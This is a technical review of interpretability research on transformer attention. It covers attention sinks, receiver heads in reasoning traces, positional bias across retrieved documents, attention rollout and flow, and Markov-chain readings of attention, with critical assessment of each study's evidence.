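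This is a very indirect test of tagging. The two compression methods produce models whose weights differ throughout the network, not just in a few sinks, and the low-rank parts may preserve many other abilities that help a model learn from examples. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the tags survived compression or whether the examples carried different tags. The result is consistent with tags separating the examples, but also with any other damage that grows with the length or complexity of the prompt. A more specific test would remove only the tag's direction from the residual stream and check whether the model then confuses the examples.

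The revised paper extends the evidence to reasoning models, where the mechanism involves more heads, and to models that normalise their queries and keys, where sinks are just as common. It also reports that a simple classifier can read information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true, so the tags must differ between texts. If the sink is the full stop after the statement, it has to gather information from the words before it and pass it to the words after it, so one token could perform both mechanisms. But as with the reconstructions in *LLM-Microscope*, the classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it.

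Some sinks inside a text may be of a different kind. The first newline in Oskin's census, with its very large residual vector, looks like a second copy of the first-token sink, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the first-token sink mainly absorbs surplus attention. Wong, Zhang and colleagues note in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* that most later sinks in earlier studies resembled the first-token sink in that they appeared at the same layer and persisted through the rest of the network. They also identify a class of sinks that differs fundamentally from these, which they call secondary sinks.

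### Adding commas and adding attention

If attention to punctuation and other function tokens holds context together, increasing that attention should help. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1B and 3B Llama-3.2 models. They started from the idea that function tokens form a relay chain, in which each token holds some context from nearby words and the next one picks it up.

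They confirmed that direct attention fades quickly with distance. In GPT-2, the average weight on the token 10 positions back was 52 percent lower than on the token 5 positions back, and at 80 positions it was 92 percent lower. The drop was smaller in OPT-1.3B, at 38 and 82 percent. They also found that in English Wikipedia text, 96 to 98 percent of non-function tokens lie within the estimated range of a function token (an article, preposition or punctuation mark). This makes a relay chain possible, but it mostly reflects how common function tokens are.

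Next, they replaced all function tokens of one type before a target word with newlines and measured how much the probability of the target fell. As a control, they replaced equally many random content words. Replacing prepositions did more damage than the control at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, but at none in Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing punctuation did more damage than the control at only one of 62 combinations of model and distance. This is weaker evidence against a special role for punctuation than it appears, because a newline is itself a separator, so the experiment largely exchanged one separator for another. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge this problem, and also that average effects differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs.

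They then added commas, which worked better at what the paper calls clause boundaries than when inserted every 10 or 20 tokens, or only where function tokens were scarce. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the target's probability fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the same number of random content words. In Llama-3.2-3B, at a distance of 50, the commas moved the target up 3,294 places in the model's ranking of roughly 128,000 possible next tokens, compared with 280 for the control.

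These results are weaker than they sound. In GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B the commas lowered the target's probability, and they count as a benefit only because random words generally lowered it more. The paper is also inconsistent about which direction counts as harm, since it describes slight increases in Llama-3.2-1B as harmful. The control words were inserted at random places, so the comparison mixes the effect of the token with the effect of its position. A stray noun in the middle of a phrase is also likely to disrupt a model's prediction more than a comma. The rule for clause boundaries was crude too. It put a comma between any two adjacent content words, which would turn "large language models" into "large, language, models".

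For the main experiment, Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights themselves. They added a bias to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers:

A′[t,s] = exp(q[t]·k[s] / √d + B[s]) / Σ exp(q[t]·k[u] / √d + B[u]), with the sum running over all positions u from 1 to t

B[s] is a constant δ if the token at s is a function token and zero otherwise. The experiments used values of δ from 0.1 to 2. At δ = 2, attention to function tokens reportedly rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and by 24 percent in Llama-3.2-1B.

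The extra attention brought no consistent gain. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens, which Dangal and Shakya count as a net effect of about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points.

Dangal and Shakya reconcile the two experiments by distinguishing a token's content from the attention it receives. An inserted comma adds a position where the model can build up information about the surrounding text, while the bias only directs more attention to existing positions. In their view, function tokens help through what their internal vectors contain, and attention mass only shows where attention goes. They warn that methods such as H2O, which delete tokens with low accumulated attention, may therefore discard tokens that matter. Chen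 and colleagues' finding that keeping separators by type slightly outperformed H2O is consistent with this warning.

This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Dangal and Shakya describe the content of existing function tokens as fixed, but a bias in every layer also changes what those tokens gather. By the second layer, a comma's vector already reflects the altered attention in the first, so the intervention changed both content and attention. The amount of attention a comma receives also matters, because its content can reach other positions only through attention. At most, the result suggests that a uniform increase in attention beyond what the model learned in training doesn't help.

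The increase is also puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight by e², about 7.4, relative to tokens without the bias. For the total to rise by only 16 to 24 percent, function tokens would already need to hold roughly four fifths of the attention, which is implausible in models with a first-token sink. The starting values that Dangal and Shakya give, 0.0113 and 0.0112, nearly match their averages for all tokens five positions back, so the check may have covered all tokens at that distance. If so, attention to function tokens rose by much more than 16 to 24 percent, and the intervention was more disruptive than it appears. They checked only at a distance of five tokens, and note that the bias might have had less effect further back.

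It is also unclear what the gains and losses measure. The paper gives them in percentage points of "degradation", a term it formally defines only as the drop in attention as distance increases. If the bias results use that definition, they describe attention rather than prediction.

The results for each Llama model also come from only two random seeds. Llama-3.2-3B showed its largest loss at a δ of 0.1, which changes relative weights by only about a tenth, so chance may have played a part. All the models have at most 3.2 billion parameters and read no more than 512 tokens at a time. The method also applies the same correction to every head, although a head that copies names and a head that tracks clauses are unlikely to need the same one. Dangal and Shakya state most of these limits themselves and call the Llama-3.2-3B result preliminary.

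As further support, Dangal and Shakya tested whether the models could recall a made-up name from one of four similar facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the three others in 84 percent of trials, Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent and GPT-2 in 10 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. These results agree with what the fading of attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya argue that they contradict it. Attention fades most in GPT-2, less in Llama-3.2-1B and least in OPT-1.3B, which is also their order from worst to best recall. The three models differ in size and design, so the comparison can't establish a cause in either direction, but it doesn't support the view that attention is only descriptive.

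The results within each model fit that view better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B's success rate rose from 36 to 84 percent, while its average attention at that distance fell by about 70 percent. But a longer gap also moved the target fact further from one of the competing facts, which made confusion less likely.

Separating the effect of content from that of attention would require changing one at a time. Busigin and Pinter did this for split words and found that swapping the first piece's values changed the result, while swapping the attention weights hardly did. The same swap at a comma, between two texts with different preceding clauses, would show whether later tokens use what the comma has stored about its clause. If the output followed the swapped value, the comma would be acting as a summary. If nothing changed even though later tokens attended to it heavily,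 the comma would be at most a fixed tag or a place for surplus attention.

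## Attention to whole sentences and passages

For units longer than a phrase, researchers usually reverse the procedure. They first divide the text into sentences, reasoning steps or documents, and then add up the attention each one receives. This makes long texts manageable, because a text of 4,200 tokens has nearly nine million attention weights per head, but if it contains 144 sentences, they form only about ten thousand pairs of different sentences.

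The result shows which of the chosen spans receive the most attention and which heads concentrate on them, but it can't show that the model treats those spans as units, because the arithmetic works for any division. Cutting the same text every 30 tokens would also produce spans with high and low averages. Averaging also hides some of the evidence, since a sentence's score is the same whether the attention is spread over its words or falls entirely on its full stop.

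In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), three doctoral students marked the sentences that determine the answer to a question about a story. In 89 of 100 stories, the three sentences with the most attention in the model's last layer included every marked sentence, or were all marked if there were more than three. This agreement with human readers makes the attention scores plausible in the sense defined earlier, but a model could attend to the right words without representing the sentence as a whole. The figure also depends on story length. In a five-sentence story, three sentences picked at random would include any given one 60 percent of the time.

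### Receiver heads in reasoning traces

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. It examines DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The researchers chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 reasoning traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as making a plan, recalling a fact, computing something or expressing doubt.

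For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, and then averaged each column of the resulting table:

B[i,j] = average of A[t,s] over all tokens t in sentence i and all tokens s in sentence j

V[j] = average of B[i,j] over the sentences i that come at least four sentences after j

V[j] is the vertical attention score of sentence j. It leaves out attention from the nearest sentences to reduce the effect of ordinary local attention. Because the score is an average per token, long sentences have no automatic advantage, but short ones can have one. If only the full stop receives attention, with an average weight of 0.01, a four-token sentence scores 0.0025 and a 40-token sentence scores 0.00025. Expressions of doubt such as "Hmm, let's see." are often short, so attention to punctuation could account for part of a high score.

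Next, they looked for heads whose scores have a few sharp peaks. Their measure was kurtosis, the average fourth power of a score's distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

kurtosis = average over j of ((V[j] − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and each has either a low or a high score. The kurtosis is 1 if half of the sentences are high, about 8 if ten are high, and 98 if only one is. A head that gives one sentence 0.002 and all others 0.001 has the same kurtosis as a head that gives one sentence a hundred times as much as each of the others. Kurtosis therefore identifies heads that single out a few sentences, but it doesn't measure how strongly they do so.

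Bogdan and colleagues call heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads" and the sentences these heads focus on "broadcasting sentences". Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have it on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But the scores of randomly selected heads already correlated at 0.45, so much of this overlap is not specific to receiver heads. Some of it could come from sentence length, punctuation and position, which are the same for all heads.

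Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make plans, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to computations. The same three types received the most attention in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although the differences looked smaller and Bogdan and colleagues used the top 64 heads to make them clearer. Receiver heads were more common in late layers in the Qwen model, but not in the Llama model.

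Bogdan and colleagues point out that position also affects the scores in two opposite ways. Sentences late in a trace share attention with more earlier text, which lowers their scores. But the sentences that attend to them are closer on average, which raises their scores. As with column sums, averaging over the attending sentences removes only part of the first effect. If attention were spread evenly, sentence 20 of an average trace would still score about 1.8 times as high as sentence 100. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidates their results, but they didn't correct for it beyond skipping the nearest sentences.

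### What training and ablation reveal about receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether reasoning training produces receiver heads by running the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B. The sentences with the highest scores received 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. The comparison with the Llama model showed no such difference, and the researchers call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous". Reasoning models had generated the traces, so the base model was processing text in a style it would not normally produce.

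They then ablated heads while the Qwen model attempted 32 problems, 16 times each. Ablating 128 heads did not significantly change its accuracy of 64.1 percent. With 256 heads ablated, accuracy fell to 48.8 percent for receiver heads and 52.7 percent for control heads from the same layers. With 512 ablated, it fell to 27.7 percent for receiver heads and 37.3 percent for control heads. The difference between the two kinds of heads was clearly larger than chance would produce only at 512 (p = 0.02).

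This is modest evidence that receiver heads matter more than other heads. By the time the difference was clear, the model had lost over a quarter of its 1,920 heads. Some late layers contained so many receiver heads that the control group had to include a few of them, along with the heads of lowest kurtosis. As with Luo's ablation of BERT heads, the receiver heads may also do other things, so the experiment can't show that accuracy fell because the model could no longer attend to the broadcasting sentences.

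### Resampling a sentence and blocking attention to it

Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with two measures obtained by changing something and observing the effect. The first is resampling. They had the model continue a trace 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of different meaning. They then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between these and the second set. The same continuations also show whether a sentence makes a particular later sentence more likely.

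For the second measure, they blocked all attention to a sentence, in every layer and head, while the model processed the rest of the trace again. They recorded how much the model's predictions changed at each later token and averaged the changes over each later sentence. Blocking measures a sentence's direct effect on later text, while resampling also includes indirect effects, because a different sentence can lead the model to write different text after it.

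The table gives the average rank correlations between the three measures across the 20 traces.

| Measures compared | Unit | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Blocking and resampling | pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | pairs of sentences | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

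The correlation between attention and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so attention carries some information about influence. But the correlation was only 0.22, so many of the most attended sentences will have little effect on what follows, and some influential ones will receive little attention. Self-checking sentences, for example, ranked high in attention but low in effect on the final answer.

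The two interventions agree no better with each other than with attention scores, except over short distances, so the weak correlations are not necessarily evidence against attention scores. Resampling is noisy with only 100 continuations, and a model can often reach the same answer another way. Blocking a sentence throughout the model creates a situation that never occurred in training. Attention scores also take much less compute, because they need no additional runs. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) already uses receiver heads to pick out important sentences in reasoning traces. Because the correlations are so low, it is safer to use such scores to choose which sentences to intervene on than to use them in place of an intervention.

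One trace shows how the measures complement each other. In it, the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer of 19. Resampling identifies sentence 13 as the turning point. Blocking links the doubt about 20 in sentence 12 to the conflicting result in sentence 43 and to the explanation in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

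Receiver heads attend to sentences that start a computation or state a result. Bogdan and colleagues use these sentences to divide the trace into chunks, such as writing down a formula, working it out and checking it. The chunks make sense to a reader, but they come from interpreting the peaks in attention, and the attention scores don't show that the sentences between two peaks belong together.

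Li, Dong and colleagues found a clearer effect in a related experiment on single tokens (*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, 2025). They measured how much attention each token receives from later tokens within a set distance, using the heads in Qwen3-4B-Base that attend furthest back. They then replaced a token with another of the model's likely choices and let the model continue. In 87 percent of trials on 70 maths problems, replacing a highly attended token changed the words of the continuation more than replacing one that received little attention.

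The highly attended tokens may be at points where the solution could have gone several ways. Li and colleagues report that these tokens often appear at or just after the start of a new chunk of text, where the model is less certain what comes next. Replacing a token there would change the continuation whether or not later tokens attended to it. Li and colleagues locate the chunks from the rows of the attention matrix, without dividing the text in advance. In heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens, attention reaches further back at the start of a chunk and then stays close until the next one.

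### Several documents in one prompt

Many systems answer questions by placing several retrieved documents in the prompt. Models often use documents at the beginning and end of the list better than those in the middle, and attention follows the same pattern. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They measured the average attention per token that each document received from the last position in the prompt. Whichever documents came first and last received the most, even when the researchers shuffled the order.

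Content also had an effect. The tenth document received more attention when it contained the answer than when the documents were in random order. To separate the two influences, Hsieh and colleagues assumed that they simply add up:

attention to document k = relevance of the document + bias of position k

Placing the same dummy document at each position gave an estimate of the positional bias, which was then subtracted from the raw attention. When the relevant document was in the middle of 20, it ranked among the top three by raw attention in 21 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent by chance. After the subtraction, it ranked in the top three in 68 percent. The model had attended to the relevant document more than expected for its position, but still less than to irrelevant documents near the ends.

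Attention also corresponded to which documents the model used. Hsieh and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong when the relevant document was in the middle. In 74 percent of them, the document whose words best matched the model's answer was in the half that received more attention. This is a correlation, and the figure could reflect a separate preference for the first document.

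*Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. It averages the attention from the question's tokens to each document and calls the dip in the middle the attention basin. The causal mask's bias toward early columns does not explain the pattern, because the question comes after all the documents and all of its tokens can attend to every document.

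To find the cause, Yi and colleagues removed all punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that 20 documents ran together. The basin disappeared. They conclude that the model treats the documents as a set and gives more attention to the first and last, much as it does with the first and last tokens of a text. If the last document received more attention only because it was close to the question, it should still have received more after the change.

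However, the change also removed the kinds of tokens that often act as attention sinks. If full stops, brackets and labels receive much of the attention within each document, removing them could flatten the pattern even if the model doesn't treat the documents as a set. Yi and colleagues made all three changes at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which one mattered. Removing only the labels, or replacing the punctuation with other separators, would help distinguish these explanations.

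Chowdhury offers a different explanation for the weakness in the middle. He measured how strongly each position in the input influences the model's final vector, and found high influence at both ends even in untrained models. Early tokens can influence the final vector along many paths through the layers, and the last token's own vector passes straight up the residual stream. But this effect builds up over many layers, and in a single untrained layer the question attends to all documents equally. Chowdhury's account therefore doesn't directly explain the basin in the attention weights.

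His results for a trained model support part of Yi and colleagues' interpretation. When he joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the trained model's influence scores had sharp peaks at the joins, but the untrained model's did not. The trained model had evidently learned to respond to a change of document without a separator. The excerpts kept their punctuation, though, and influence is a different quantity from attention.

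### What reordering the documents does

Yi and colleagues used the basin to choose a better order for documents. They first measured how much attention each position receives in a model's shallowest layer, using about 400 sample prompts. For each new question, they ranked the documents by relevance with a separate retrieval program. They then put the most relevant document in the position that receives the most attention, the second most relevant in the position that receives the second most, and so on. The table shows the average accuracy in percent. The first two datasets require combining facts from several documents, and their figures are averages over ten models. The third, MultiWOZ, requires identifying a user's requests in a dialogue, and its prompts contain worked examples instead of documents. Yi and colleagues tested it with one model.

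| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 | 45.62 |
| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 | 46.36 |
| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 | 46.92 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 | 46.79 |
| Matched to the model's attention | 44.72 | 34.72 | 47.20 |

Ordering documents to match the model's attention improved accuracy by about two points over a random order on the first two datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, putting the most relevant document last achieved nearly all of that gain. Putting the most relevant documents at both ends, as a general U-shape would suggest, did worse there than a random order. The best order also varied between models. InternLM3-8B did best on both datasets with the most relevant document first.

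Position has a much smaller effect on attention than relevance. With documents in random order, those containing the answer received on average nearly four times as much attention as the others (0.0222 against 0.0058). Reordering the documents raised the average for those containing the answer only to 0.0236. In a smaller test with two relevant documents and one irrelevant one, the models answered better in the orders that gave the relevant documents the most attention. But reordering changes a document's position as well as the attention it receives, so neither experiment shows that attention caused the improvement.

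Yi and colleagues also give a proof that more attention to the correct document makes the correct answer more likely, but the conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The proof assumes that the vectors representing different documents are at right angles, so that they don't interfere with one another, and that the correct document's contribution points exactly toward the answer. The vectors of real documents on the same topic are unlikely to be at right angles. The proof also assumes the U-shaped position bias, so only the measurements show that this bias exists.

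Attention sorting, a method from 2023, reorders the documents in a prompt by how much attention they receive. It adds up the attention from the first token of the answer to each document, over all layers and heads, and moves the most attended documents to the end. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the method on prompts of about 28,000 tokens. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments.

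One round of sorting raised LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct's accuracy from 72.8 to 94.8 percent. The relevant document ended up at position 165 of about 166 on average, so total attention identified it almost perfectly. For YaRN-Llama-2-7B, which strongly favours recent text, one round raised accuracy only from 35.8 to 47.2 percent, while five rounds raised it to 70.7 percent.

Tang and colleagues expected position bias in the scores to explain most of this gap. They estimated the bias from the less attended documents in each prompt and removed it, but a single round still reached only 55.8 percent, closing 37 percent of the gap. Even that result may be too high, because they chose the settings using the test questions. The correction may have fallen short because the attention to a distant document is sometimes too faint to distinguish from noise. Subtracting the average for its position can't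 restore a missing signal, but moving the document closer gives the model another chance to attend to it.

### Finding links in very long texts

Averaging attention over sentences still requires computing the full matrix first. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the matrix of a single head takes up 20 gigabytes, and a model has hundreds of heads. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, avoid storing it by searching for the strongest links between blocks of text. They use blocks of 32 tokens to approximate sentences and 128 tokens to approximate paragraphs. For each block of queries, the method works as follows:

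1. Divide the earlier text into k equal stretches.
2. Split each stretch in half and score each half by the strongest match between any query in the block and any key in the half's first available block.
3. Keep the k halves with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat the splitting and scoring until each remaining stretch is a single block.

A text of 10,240 tokens has 320 blocks of 32. With k = 8, each stretch starts with up to 40 blocks, so about six rounds are enough. Each round scores 16 halves, which makes about 96 comparisons for a query block near the end, compared with 320 for checking every block. The search can miss a link because a single block represents each half, and if that block matches poorly, the method may discard a strongly matching block later in that half.

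Rosser and colleagues then run the model with only the selected links and look for the smallest k at which it still produces the same two output tokens in a row. They don't prune the first three layers, because doing so can severely damage performance. On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method removed 97 to 99 percent of the links. On tests where Gemma 3 1B had to find a planted fact, it removed 90 to 96 percent.

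These percentages count links, not the attention they carry. A single block containing a sink can hold most of a head's attention, so the few remaining links may account for much more than 1 to 10 percent of it. Matching two tokens is also a weak test of whether the model still works normally, although Rosser and colleagues report that a model that passes usually reproduces the whole output.

The attention peaks that Bogdan and colleagues found for sentences also appeared for blocks of 32 tokens, whose boundaries don't depend on grammar, so concentrated attention on part of a reasoning trace is not evidence that the model divides the trace into sentences. The most attended blocks differed somewhat from the most attended sentences. Blocks that set up the problem or gave the final answer received the most attention, which Rosser and colleagues attribute to attention sinks at the start and local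 attention near the end. Planning, doubt and self-checking also stood out in longer traces, but computation dominated in shorter ones. The method identified different receiver heads at different text lengths, so a head's role in one trace may not carry over to a longer one.

For the planted fact, Rosser and colleagues also compared the links at k = 6, where the model found the fact, with those at k = 3, where it did not. The additional links at k = 6 formed two routes from the fact to the output, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks. Some of these links may be unrelated to the fact, since a larger k adds links everywhere. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for the method, and it leaves out the residual stream and the feed-forward layers.

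## Following attention through several layers

Most analyses count an attention weight as attention to the token at the position it points to, which is exact only in the first layer. From the second layer on, each position also holds information that earlier layers brought in from other positions. Suppose a comma attends only to "Paris" in layer 1, and a later verb attends only to the comma in layer 2. Adding up both layers gives one unit of attention to "Paris" and one to the comma, but the totals don't show that the verb may have received information about Paris.

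Any average over all layers, such as the one in *DAC*, has this problem. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer classifier whose attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They suggest that the vectors had mixed so much by then that they may all have carried similar information. They proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two methods for tracing attention back to the input tokens.

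### Rollout and flow

Both methods treat the model as a network of links, with one node for each position in each layer. The links are the attention weights, averaged over the heads of a layer. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector upward, Abnar and Zuidema give this path the same weight as attention:

Ā_l = ½ A_l + ½ I

A_l is the averaged attention matrix of layer l, and I is the identity matrix, in which each position gives a weight of 1 to itself. Each row of Ā_l still sums to one.

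Rollout takes each link as the proportion of a position's content that comes from the position at the other end. The share that travels along a path is the product of its links, and the total share is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the matrices of all layers does both at once:

R_L = Ā_L · Ā_(L−1) · … · Ā_1

R_L[t,s] is the share of input token s in position t after L layers. With three tokens and even causal attention in every layer, position 3 gives each token 1/3 of its attention. Halving these weights and adding 1/2 to position 3's link to itself gives links of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. After one layer, token 1 makes up 1/6 of position 3, or about 0.17. In layer 2, position 3 takes 1/6 from position 1, which is entirely token 1; 1/6 from position 2, which is 1/4 token 1; and 2/3 from itself, which is 1/6 token 1. Token 1's share of position 3 rises to 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/9, or about 0.32.

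Flow treats the links as pipes with limited capacity and finds the most that could pass between a position and an input token. A path carries no more than its narrowest link allows, and paths that use the same link share its capacity. In the example, three paths connect position 3 to token 1, and the narrowest link in each has a capacity of 1/6, so the flow is 0.50.

| Weight of each input token at position 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
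|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the raw attention weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rollout, 1 layer | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Rollout, 2 layers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Flow, 2 layers | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rollout, 12 layers | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Flow values don't add up to one, so they can rank tokens but can't be read as proportions. Flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

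Neither method follows the actual vectors. Both assume that the residual path and attention contribute equally, average over heads in a way that hides their differences, and leave out the feed-forward layers. They also ignore the norms of the value vectors, so an attention weight of 0.9 on a sink whose value vector is near zero still counts as 45 percent of the position's content.

### Testing the traced weights

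Abnar and Zuidema's classifier read a sentence up to its verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". The classifier was right 96 percent of the time. To measure each token's importance, Abnar and Zuidema replaced it with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation, over 2,000 sentences, between this measure and the attention of the classification token, whose final vector produces the answer.

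| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention weights predict importance well in layer 1 but hardly at all in the middle layers, as expected if mixing is the problem. Rollout and flow restore most of the lost correlation. But raw attention in layer 1 does about as well as either method does after all six layers, so in this model an analyst could have gotten similar results from the first layer without tracing attention through the others. The correlations also vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.27 for both methods in most layers.

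The advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. They compared the last layer's weights with input gradients, another measure of importance, and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Individual sentences suggest how the methods might help diagnose model behavior. In a sentence the classifier got wrong, both methods gave a high weight to a plural noun that was not the subject. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow matched BERT's choice of pronoun, while in a similar sentence both methods did. These few examples can't show which method is more reliable.

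*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the model, and compared their methods only with raw attention. This objection matters more for plausibility than for faithfulness. Image models allow an independent check because people can mark where the object is. On a set of ImageNet pictures marked this way, rollout labelled 73.5 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 67.8 percent for a vision transformer's raw attention and 79.7 percent for the paper's own method, which also uses gradients.

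### Attention as a Markov chain

The comparison on ImageNet comes from Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, who follow attention through repeated steps of a single matrix. A Markov chain is a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. Because each row of an attention matrix sums to one, A[t,s] can serve as the probability of jumping from token t to token s. If p_k[s] is the probability of being at token s after k jumps, then

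p_(k+1)[s] = Σ p_k[t] A[t,s], with the sum running over all positions t

The usual summaries of attention describe a single jump. A jump from token t gives row t of the matrix, and a jump from a random token gives the column sums divided by n, which is the marginal attention of Maiorca and colleagues. Rollout is also a chain, but it uses a different layer's matrix for each jump.

Further jumps add indirect attention. If many tokens attend to a name and the name attends to a date, the date gains weight even though few tokens attend to it directly. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages on the same principle, since a link from an important page counts for more. If the chain can get from every token to every other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, the probabilities settle at a steady state π that doesn't depend on the starting point:

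π[s] = Σ π[t] A[t,s], with the sum running over all positions t

Erel and colleagues call this steady state TokenRank and use it as a score of each token's global importance.

Before reaching the steady state, the chain can stay for a long time in a metastable state, which is a group of tokens that attend mostly to one another. Suppose four tokens form two pairs, and each token gives 0.48 of its attention to itself, 0.48 to its partner and 0.02 to each token of the other pair. A chain that starts in one pair has a 0.96 probability of still being there after one jump, and it crosses over after 25 jumps on average. The probability that it is in the original pair is 0.72 after ten jumps and 0.5 in the long run. TokenRank gives each token 0.25, so the steady state doesn't show the pairs. An analyst looking for groups has to stop the chain earlier or look at the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue,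 which measures how slowly the effect of the starting point fades and is 0.92 in this example.

The model never makes these repeated jumps. Each head applies its attention matrix once, and the next layer computes new matrices from the updated vectors. Repeating the jumps can reveal structure in a matrix, but it doesn't trace information through the model, which is what rollout is meant to do.

### Results in image models

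Erel and colleagues tested the idea only on image models. In their main test, they used the attention inside FLUX, an image generator, to find the part of a picture that matches a word such as "cat". The table shows three percentage scores on 4,276 pictures.

| | Accuracy | Overlap with the marked object | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 80.6 | 64.0 | 87.2 |
| Two jumps | 84.1 | 70.2 | 94.3 |
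| Three jumps | 79.3 | 63.3 | 89.8 |
| Best earlier method | 83.1 | 71.0 | 90.5 |

A second jump improved all three scores, probably because patches of the same object attend to one another and reinforce each other's weight. A third jump undid most of the gain. Erel and colleagues explain that in this direction the chain drifts toward tokens that send out a lot of attention, which are usually background. They also gave more weight to heads with a large second eigenvalue, but this made little difference, since two jumps with equally weighted heads scored 84.0, 70.0 and 94.3. In one head of DINO, an image model, this eigenvalue was 0.44 for a real picture and 0.16 for random pixels, so it responds to structure in the image.

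TokenRank improved on column sums by smaller amounts. With DINO, simple classifiers that saw only attention maps recognised the object in 77.5 percent of pictures using TokenRank and 75.5 percent using column sums. With CLIP, another image model, the figures were 76.1 and 75.8 percent. Erel and colleagues also removed image tokens in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a lower number means a better ranking. They kept the classification token, which ranked highest in almost every head, because accuracy would have collapsed without it. In ordinary vision transformers, TokenRank scored 0.26, column sums 0.27 and a random order 0.79. In DINOv2, the scores were 0.64, 0.71 and 0.89. A plain column sum therefore captures most of what TokenRank finds.

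They also used TokenRank to choose which image regions a generator should refine. It worked better than column sums, but both did worse than the generator without such guidance on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones.

### Why the chain fails under a causal mask

Erel and colleagues name language as a field for future work, but the steady state tells us nothing about the text in a causal language model. The reason follows from the mask. Only the last token can attend to position n, so the steady-state equation for that position has a single term:

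π[n] = π[n] A[n,n]

The last token also gives some weight to earlier tokens, so A[n,n] is less than 1 and π[n] must be zero. Once π[n] is zero, the same argument applies to position n − 1, then to each earlier position down to 2. All the probability ends up on the first token, which can attend only to itself. Every head in every causal model therefore has the same steady state for every text.

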